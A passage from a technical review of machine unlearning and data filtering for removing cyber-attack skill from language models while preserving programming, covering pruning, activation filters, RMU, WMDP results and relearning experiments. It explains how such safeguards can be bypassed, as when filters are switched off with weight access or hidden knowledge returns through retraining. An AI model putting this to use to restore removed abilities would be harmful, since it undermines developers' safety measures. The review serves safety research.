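where $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on item $d$ of dataset $D$. The score compares a neuron's importance on the forget set with its importance on the retain set:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A neuron that is six times as active on code as on general text scores about 6. The procedure deletes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, measures the activations again, and repeats. Measuring again matters because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

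The forget set was code in many programming languages, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, reducing accuracy at predicting code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by 80% reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. Some neurons were evidently more important for code than for prose, but the coding ability could not be fully removed without affecting the rest.

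How well coding ability could be separated from general language ability depended on the model. The largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 points in an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights and 46.2 in a Pythia model of similar size. Separation was generally worse in smaller models. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to remove, but were surprised to find the reverse. Separation was also better in Galactica and RoBERTa, two other families trained with dropout, than in Pythia. But the four families differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not establish the cause. If dropout is responsible, developers can partly control separation through how they train a model. Gradient routing,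 a later training method, is designed to produce such separation.

How cleanly a skill could be removed also depended on which skills were being separated. A vision model could lose its ability to recognise birds with little harm to its recognition of other things. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. The Python case is the closest of these comparisons to exploit development, since Python shares loops, functions and most of its logic with the languages that were supposed to stay.

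Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether the pruning removed knowledge of programming or the ability to handle text laid out like code. They measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a word or fragment of text), and much of code is brackets, indentation and repeated names. A model that could no longer predict these would score badly even if it still understood algorithms. Because of the cost, they did not test how quickly further training would restore the skill.

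### Adjusting neurons and blocking queries

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, report much cleaner results. They observe that the same neuron often serves several skills but takes different values for each, so deleting it does needless harm. Their two methods intervene while the model is running, without deleting anything or doing any training.

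Neuron Adjust treats neurons one at a time.

1. Run the model on examples of the skill to forget and the skill to retain, and record each neuron's value just before it becomes an activation.
2. Fit a bell curve to each set of values, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for the forgotten skill, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the retained one. Select the neurons whose two means differ most, between 0.5% and 3% of the total in the main tests.
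3. When the model is in use and a selected neuron takes the value $v$, calculate how likely that value is under each curve, $p_f$ and $p_r$. If $p_r$ is at least as large, leave the value alone.
4. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, replace $v$ with
$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

The formula places the value the same number of standard deviations from the retained skill's mean, but on the opposite side. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on Python, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4, which is one standard deviation above the Python average, becomes −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. The neuron now behaves much as it does during mathematics, and any information it carried about the Python problem is inverted.

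Key Space Detection looks at all the neurons in a layer together. It records the full list of activations, called the key vector, at the end of each query in the forget set, and calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every neuron $i$. These define a box with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A key vector $v$ is inside the box if

$$|v_i - \mu_i| < \alpha\sigma_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

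where $\alpha$ sets the size of the box. At each step of writing an answer, the method checks whether the current key vector is inside. If it is, the method stops the model and replaces the answer with the message "Your query is not valid."

Li and colleagues drew a box around the last-layer activations of Llama-3-8B on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the limit on each neuron set at $\alpha$ standard deviations. At $\alpha = 15$, the box held nearly all the mathematics questions. Between 15 and 20, it held all of them and no requests from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Above 20, a few Python requests fell inside. Limits this wide can still exclude a query because it only has to exceed the limit on one of thousands of neurons to fall outside the box.

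On most of the tasks tested, Key Space Detection reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80% relative to its original level, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. The hardest test was removing mathematics and Python skills from Llama-3-70B at the same time.

| Test | Original model | With Key Space Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
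| MBPP (Python) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (Python, stricter marking) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues also tried to remove one language out of seven, using a reading comprehension test to measure the effect. Neuron Adjust did this well for English, Spanish and Hindi. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in at least one other language dropped significantly, and they suspect that the model uses a common set of neuron values for these languages. Key Space Detection did less damage to the other languages. They ran the method three times for each experiment and reported the best result, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

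Selective pruning, their baseline, could remove mathematics and leave Python mostly intact. But when they used it to remove Python and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, which is fewer than 50 in Llama-3-8B. Apparently, a few neurons that are much more active on Python than on mathematics can still be essential for producing coherent text.

### Siblings are easier to part than a whole and its components

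Key Space Detection leaves every weight unchanged, even though its scores look like the selective removal a safety team would want. It is a filter that reads the model's activations instead of its text, recognises a kind of question and refuses to answer. A score of 0.5% obtained this way is therefore no better evidence than a refusal that the model has lost an ability. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Neuron Adjust changes the computation itself, but it is also an addition that can be switched off.

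The MMLU score in the table hints that the model can still do mathematics. MMLU includes several hundred questions on mathematics, from elementary to university level, and others on computer science. A model that had lost both subjects should do noticeably worse on those questions, yet the overall score changed by only a tenth of a point. The box around GSM8K probably contains word problems written in the style of GSM8K but not a multiple-choice question about fractions. MBPP+ can't rule out something similar for Python, because it marks answers more strictly than MBPP but uses the same sort of programming problem.

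A deeper problem is that the experiments chose pairs of skills in which neither is built out of the other. School mathematics and Python share some general abilities, but neither is a component of the other, and the same is true of Spanish and Hindi, of birds and other objects, and of the two families of parity tasks. A network could in principle store the two skills in each pair entirely separately, and the experiments measured how close it came to doing so. Programming, however, is a part of exploit development. A fair proxy for that case would be to remove the ability to solve mathematical word problems while keeping arithmetic and reading comprehension, and then test both of the kept abilities with problems of similar difficulty. None of these experiments on language models tried this. Li and colleagues themselves say that removing one skill while retaining another that depends heavily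 on it needs a more fine-grained analysis.

Most of the work in writing an exploit is ordinary programming, so for most of that work the model's activations should look much as they do during debugging. If the box around exploit development is small enough to let programmers debug, it will also let most of the exploit through. A larger $\alpha$ would expand the box and start to block the programmers. A simple text filter could already catch the parts that stand out, such as an explicit request for an attack.

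### Neurons with one job

All of these methods work less well if neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. For several years, most interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, believed that neurons were polysemantic. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that became active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network that has more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. On that view, pruning a neuron to remove one concept will usually damage several others.

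*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field has misread its evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that much of what looks like mixing comes from neurons that started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how much weight one gives to faint activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

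Two further studies in November had similar findings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some really are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

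If these findings hold up, a developer can tell more easily what a neuron does before pruning it, and should destroy fewer unrelated concepts by accident. But a neuron with a single function can still be used in many skills. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to the output, both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to weaken a fact about hacking could also weaken one about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

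*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This suggests that large models combine a great many neurons at every step, however readable each neuron is. The counts cover everything a model does with a token, so they do not measure the size of any one skill.

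A skill may have no neurons of its own, even if each neuron represents a single concept. Exploit development might use separate neurons for memory addresses, loops and error messages, but debugging would need all of them too. Much of what makes the work an exploit is how the model combines these concepts, and there may be no neurons used only for that combination. The set $U_S \setminus U_C$ could therefore be nearly empty even if every neuron had only one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so new behaviour can come from existing functions. Neurons for skill-specific knowledge, such as a particular attack technique, are better candidates for removal because ordinary programming has little use for them.

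## How well does unlearning cut cyber knowledge while sparing programming?

A developer can remove a skill by training the model further, with an objective that rewards it for handling attack material badly and penalises any change on other text. The training determines which weights change, so the developer doesn't have to find the skill's neurons first. Most unlearning research works this way, and most of the work on computer security uses one multiple-choice test to evaluate the result.

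### A quiz that stands in for a skill

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The academics and consultants who wrote the questions left out the most dangerous knowledge because a public test would have spread it. They asked instead about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, hoping that a model that loses this knowledge will lose the most dangerous knowledge too. The biology results give some support for this, since accuracy on 122 withheld questions fell along with accuracy on the public ones. The paper reports no such check for computer security.

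The cyber part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions. They cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target, through finding a flaw and preparing to use it, to keeping control of the machine. About 44% require the model to interpret assembly code, a function or a captured network packet. Most of the rest are about concepts, techniques and well-known tools.

WMDP-Cyber tests both code reading, which is a component ability, and knowledge specific to the skill. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) likewise describes it as a mixture of dangerous security knowledge and harmless computing knowledge. A model that lost only the skill-specific knowledge should still be able to answer many of the code-reading questions and score well above the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers in this area nonetheless tend to treat a score near 25% as success.

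### Turning attack text into noise

Li, Pan and colleagues released an unlearning method with the benchmark, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU trains the model to turn that list into noise when the text is about attacks, and to leave it alone otherwise. The first part of its loss function is

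$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set with $L_f$ tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of numbers for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction of length 1, and $c$ sets the target's distance along it. The loss is the average squared distance from that target, so reducing it moves the numbers for every token of every attack passage towards the same meaningless point. The choice of direction hardly matters. According to Li, Pan and colleagues, the method works because the numbers become so large that later layers have difficulty processing them.

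The second part protects everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $M_{\text{frozen}}$ is the original model, $x_r$ is a passage from the retain set and $L_r$ is its length. This term grows whenever the new model represents harmless text differently from the old one. The full loss is

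$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

with $\alpha$ between 350 and 1,600 depending on the model. Training changes only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

This loss doesn't measure what knowledge remains in the weights. A model could reach a low loss by detecting attack text and scrambling its own activations, while the knowledge in its other layers stays intact. Li, Pan and colleagues concede that because RMU changes only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

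The forget set consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the loss did not directly protect programming. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless passages on operating systems, databases and systems programming, but they left these out of the retain set because RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the forgotten text. Similar text tended to teach the model the same things again.

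They removed biology and cyber knowledge together from three open models, then tested each model on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, and on the two MMLU subjects closest to security. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
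| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. They reduced the WMDP-Cyber score only to between 35% and 40%, and lowered the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

RMU's collateral losses are concentrated in subjects close to the one it targets. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, Yi-34B's score fell by 84% on WMDP-Cyber, 64% on MMLU's computer security questions and 4% on MMLU as a whole. The computer security questions are introductory, and a defender would want a model to know the answers. College computer science seems to survive, but MMLU has only 100 questions on it, so Yi-34B's six-point drop could be chance, and a real loss of similar size in another model could go unnoticed.

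Zephyr-7B's score of 28% on WMDP-Cyber after RMU is also suspiciously low. If the model had started out equally good at all the cyber questions, and RMU had reduced it to guessing on everything except the code-reading ones, it would still have scored about 33%. The lower score implies that it got worse at reading code too, at least in questions that look like security work, unless it was already close to guessing on the code-reading questions before RMU.

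### What a quiz score can't show

The WMDP Benchmark cautions that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to put the knowledge together in the right order. That ability is the difference between a composite skill and its parts. GPT-4 scored 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber, only three points above Mixtral, although it led Mixtral by 15 points on MMLU. WMDP-Cyber barely separates the two models, so it is probably a poor guide to which of them could carry out a long technical task.

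They are more confident about low scores, which they think mean a model probably lacks the knowledge. But a method can lower the score without removing anything, as Key Space Detection does. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The method reduced WMDP-Cyber from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%, almost exactly RMU's results.

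Written answers show differences that don't appear in multiple-choice scores. *AGT^AO* (2026) compares what Zephyr-7B wrote about password storage after several kinds of unlearning. One version produced a jumble of keywords, while another declined to answer and then gave the answer in brackets. The methods also differed in how much they damaged neighbouring subjects. The paper's own method left the college computer science score at 51%, against 50% before, but another cut it to 15%. That is well below guessing, so the model had probably lost the ability to handle the question format as well as whatever knowledge it lost.

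An average can also hide which parts of a skill remain. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, UNCD-Cyber, with about 34,000 questions on attack techniques in 13 groups and 2,000 on ordinary computer science. Each question is labelled with the techniques it draws on, so the researchers can estimate a model's mastery of each group. Two common unlearning methods reduced overall accuracy by similar amounts, yet knowledge of some groups, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, persisted. The average was still a fair summary, with a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and estimated mastery across the unlearned models. For a composite skill, however, the average may be the wrong measure, because losing one essential step completely could block an attack, while losing a fifth of every step might only slow it.

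Lang and colleagues left the hardest cases out of their training data. They had a language model rate security reports from 0 to 5 for relevance to attacks, put those rated 5 in the forget set and those rated below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest. Damage to wanted abilities seems most likely in the discarded reports, which mix attack and defence, but the model was trained neither to forget nor to retain them.

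### Protecting the directions that harmless work uses

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect these close neighbours explicitly. The four-step method works with directions in a model's activations, and a direction can combine many neurons.

1. Run harmless queries from the same field as the dangerous ones. At a chosen weight matrix $W$, record the activation vector $h$ that enters it for each token.
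2. Average over all $N$ tokens to get
$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum h h^{T}.$$
The eigenvectors of $K$ are the directions that the harmless queries use, and the eigenvalues say how heavily they use each one.
3. Keep the $r$ most heavily used directions, as many as it takes to account for a share $\tau$ of the total, usually 95%. Put them in the columns of a matrix $V_r$.
4. Build the projector
$$P^{\perp} = I - V_r V_r^{T},$$
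which deletes from any vector the part that lies along those directions. Allow only changes of the form $W' = W + \Delta W\,P^{\perp}$.

If a harmless activation lies within the protected directions, then $P^{\perp}h = 0$ and $W'h = Wh$, so the edit has no effect on it. Other activations from the harmless queries have a small part outside those directions, which on average makes up at most $1-\tau$ of their squared length. The guarantee covers only the kind of query in step 1, and anything else the model does is protected only to the extent that it uses the same directions.

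There are two ways to choose $\Delta W$. Projected LoRA trains a small added matrix to make the model worse at predicting attack text. Closed-Form Weight Surgery needs no training. It subtracts the main directions of attack text, except for what the projector protects.

The construction works like pruning only the neurons that the composite skill uses and its components don't, but with directions instead of neurons. It has the same weakness, because if exploit development uses the same directions as debugging, then $P^{\perp}h$ is close to zero for both, and the edit barely affects exploit development. Ronchetti found that harmless queries took up only 8% of the dimensions at the relevant matrices in the last quarter of the layers, which leaves plenty of room for edits. But this doesn't establish that the dangerous skill depends on the unused dimensions.

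Ronchetti tested the method with ConceptGuard, a set of 2,595 pairs that each match a hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field. For example, the hazardous request might be about exploiting a flaw and the harmless one about checking that a patch works. Ronchetti used the harmless halves of 2,076 pairs to find the protected directions and the other 519 pairs for testing. The table gives results for Projected LoRA at $\tau = 0.95$.

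| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After the edit, Qwen3.5-4B answered far fewer hazardous requests, but its WMDP score barely fell. SmolLM3-3B, which refused almost nothing before the edit, did not start refusing. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mostly steers a model towards refusals it had already learned. Granite-4.2-3B did lose cyber knowledge, but it also lost 20 points of general knowledge. General knowledge fell in every setting where WMDP-Cyber fell substantially, and protecting more directions restored both together.

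The paper also reports "boundary accuracy" of at least 99.6% on the harmless requests, but this measures only how often the model complied, not whether its answers were any good. Granite still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after losing well over a third of its MMLU score. Compliance did not drop in a control version without the projector either, so we can't tell from this measure whether the projector protected anything. Ronchetti did not test programming or compare the method with RMU.

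### Almost nobody has tested the programming

No one seems to have published results from removing cyber knowledge from a capable model and then having it write, debug and review real software, whether in short coding exercises or in long tasks that the model carries out on its own. Work on cyber unlearning uses quizzes to test whether models keep harmless computing knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, for example, reports little damage to performance on general computing questions. Studies that do test programming have removed something other than cyber knowledge.

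*UNBIND* (2026), the most informative of these, aims to stop code models from reproducing particular programs they have memorised. It reduced overlap with the memorised code by 97% to 99%, and the models solved at most two fewer problems on one set of short programming exercises and six fewer on another. Like the redirection method above, it changes no weights. Several of the 14 methods it was compared with also stopped the copying, but they substantially reduced programming ability. The researchers found those losses only because they tested programming directly. There is little reason to assume that cyber unlearning harms programming less, since its target is much closer to programming as a whole than one memorised program is.

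*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) comes closer to security. Its forget set has 1,916 examples of insecure code, covering 50 recognised types of weakness, and the paper measures what the model keeps with a standard set of programming exercises. However, its goal is to stop the model writing flawed code, which is nearly the reverse of removing an attack skill. The resulting model might be just as good at finding and exploiting flaws in other people's code.

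Unlearning can damage programming when programming is the target. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used a model's own answers to short Python exercises as the forget set and school mathematics as the retain set. The model's score on the stricter version of those exercises fell to zero, while it kept its mathematical ability. As in the earlier experiments on Python and mathematics, however, neither skill is a component of the other.

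*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports coding scores, for a model that had to forget fictitious authors. But it compares two unlearned versions of the model, so we can infer little about how much unlearning reduced the model's coding ability.

### Losing the ability to combine

Tests of image generators offer evidence on a kind of damage that quizzes would miss. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that draws pictures from text, to see whether the edited models could still draw harmless scenes correctly. Some prompts were for a single object, and others were for two objects together, particular colours or positions, or a given number of objects.

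Several methods left the parts almost untouched and damaged the combinations.

| Method | Nudity removed | Single object drawn correctly | Two objects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 92.5% | 35.1% |
| RECELER | 95.0% | 94.4% | 25.8% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 92.8% | 26.8% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 93.8% | 34.3% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 5.6% | 0.3% |

Across the 12 methods tested this way, the score for two objects fell by 37% on average, compared with 20% for a single object. On a second benchmark, which covered all 17 methods, the average loss was 41% for positions in the picture, 29% for colours and 23% for counting. The percentage for position overstates the loss because the original model was already very bad at it, so a small absolute drop becomes a large percentage.

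Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and preserving composition, but their results include exceptions. ACE erased nearly everything and kept its average on both benchmarks, although it lost 31% on positions. One version of another method, ResAlign, removed all the nudity in the test and lost only 3% on average on the second benchmark. The most destructive methods also achieved complete erasure, but it evidently doesn't require that much damage to composition.

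The study doesn't show what happens when the target of unlearning is itself a combination of abilities, as exploit development is. Its target was nudity, a concept that appears in pictures rather than an ability assembled from drawing objects and placing them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old model that already combined objects poorly before unlearning. The need to test combinations separately probably does carry over to language models. A language model could still pass a quiz on programming concepts but get worse at using several of them together in a long debugging session. The experiments with string functions already showed that a model can have every component skill and still fail at the combined task. If unlearning causes that kind of failure in general, it would reduce both exploit development and ordinary software work, and a college computer science quiz would not detect either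 loss.

### When removed knowledge comes back

A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer access it. Li, Pan and colleagues tried to find out which by applying an early version of their method to a model and then training it on the cyber forget set. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered, but the forget set contains that knowledge, so the training may have either restored access to it or taught it again.

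Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this for facts. They define removal with a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

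$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

which means that someone with full access to the new weights would have no better idea of the answer than someone without them.

No one can compute this for a real model, so they test it indirectly. They collect facts that are independent of one another, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and ask about the remaining fifth. Knowing the dates of some events doesn't reveal the dates of others, so if the untaught facts return, they must have been in the weights all along. The measure is

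$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the untaught facts.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested, including RMU, when damage to other knowledge was kept small. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and a selection of WMDP questions. Stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery even when it ruined the model's other knowledge. A check with invented birthdays supports the assumption that the facts are independent. After training on four fifths of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them scored 31% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

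The results were more hopeful when the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25%, so most of the information seemed to be gone. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. If so, tests that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

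*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reports good resistance to relearning with a method that alters a model's predictions only at the least predictable tokens, such as names and technical terms. That is a sensible way to target specific knowledge and spare general ability. But the tests covered fictitious authors, news, books and facts about real people, not security, and the model had learned about the fictitious authors through fine-tuning. Ronchetti reports that a model unlearned with the projector did not recover during 100 steps of retraining. However, it had lost only about 1.2 points on WMDP-Cyber, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was hardly anything to recover. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, still asks whether current methods remove knowledge or only keep the model from expressing it under ordinary prompts.

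### Hidden or rebuilt?

Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding, and they excluded WMDP questions that test skills. Their method needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, whereas practising one programming task nearly always helps with the next. So if an edited model regained exploit development after brief retraining, the retraining might have uncovered a skill still hidden in the weights, or the model might have lost the skill and quickly rebuilt it from programming and reasoning, using the retraining examples as hints.

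Comparing two kinds of security knowledge would help to separate these explanations. Some facts are arbitrary, such as the catalogue number of an old flaw, so a model could not work them out by reasoning. Others follow from how computers work, such as why a certain kind of memory error is dangerous. An experimenter could remove both kinds, retrain the model on other examples and see which returns.

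| What happened to the knowledge | Arbitrary facts | Knowledge a model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in the weights | Return | Returns |
| Removed, then rebuilt | Stay lost | Returns |
| Removed and not rebuilt | Stay lost | Stays lost |

The test assumes that the unlearning treated both kinds alike, which may be false. The retrained reference model provides a second check. Suppose the edited model needs 50 exercises to reach a certain level at the composite task. If the reference model needs 5,000, the edited model probably retained most of the skill without showing it. If the reference model also needs about 50, the skill is easy to rebuild, and its quick return is not evidence against the unlearning method.

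Slow recovery is harder to interpret. A method like RMU scrambles how the model processes security text, and retraining has to undo that before anything else can improve. An edited model could therefore recover more slowly than the reference model even if it still has the knowledge, so the experiment needs the arbitrary facts as well as the recovery time.

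## Is it easier never to teach the skill?

Unlearning leaves it unclear whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Data filtering avoids that uncertainty by leaving chosen documents or tokens out of the training data. A model trained this way is itself a retrained reference model. It never trained on the forget set, so it learned whatever it can still do from the remaining data.

The drawback of filtering is that the developer must decide what to leave out before an expensive training run and must sort a huge dataset cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but also lists high costs, sorting errors and damage to the dataset's quality.

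### Documents and tokens

In document filtering, a classifier scores each document and the developer drops those above a threshold. This works badly when wanted and unwanted material share a page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that only about 23% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, had no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets many medical fragments through. Fragments can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short French phrases in English pages.

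Token filtering removes only the fragments. There are two versions, and both change the usual training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. Suppose a classifier flags "insert the catheter" in the sentence "She watched him insert the catheter before lunch." With loss masking, the model reads the phrase and learns to predict "before lunch" from it, but training never corrects its guesses at the phrase itself. With removal, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model sees only a gap. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some idea of what the medical words mean, because they help it predict what follows. Removal prevents that at the cost of broken sentences.

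To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used an interpretability tool that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run over the whole dataset.

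### A model that never studied medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the close neighbour to protect, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At 521 million weights, they varied how much the classifiers removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did.

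On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance. They showed no visible loss on general subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. The token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions were much less coherent and far less often correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were repetitive, while others made sense but were false. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and others confused a cold with low temperature.

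To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown. Let $C_f$ be the computation spent on training a filtered model and $L_f(C_f)$ its loss on medical text. Let $C_b$ be the computation at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss, so that $L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the model with 1.8 billion weights, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Larger models in this series train on proportionally more text, so computation grows with the square of the number of weights. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the computation is therefore about $\sqrt{7000} \approx 84$ times smaller. So the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million weights, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with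 330 million. Since 21 million is well below the smallest model in the comparison, the 7,000 figure is probably partly extrapolated.

A large slowdown also corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation $C$ grows, roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$ for some small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one 19% higher.

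Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. But adding even a few random errors to the labels made filtering much weaker. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

A developer may also want the filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

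Their explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Consistent with this, models trained with token filtering could recognise medical text but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. This ability may not help much with recognising exploits, because they consist largely of ordinary code.

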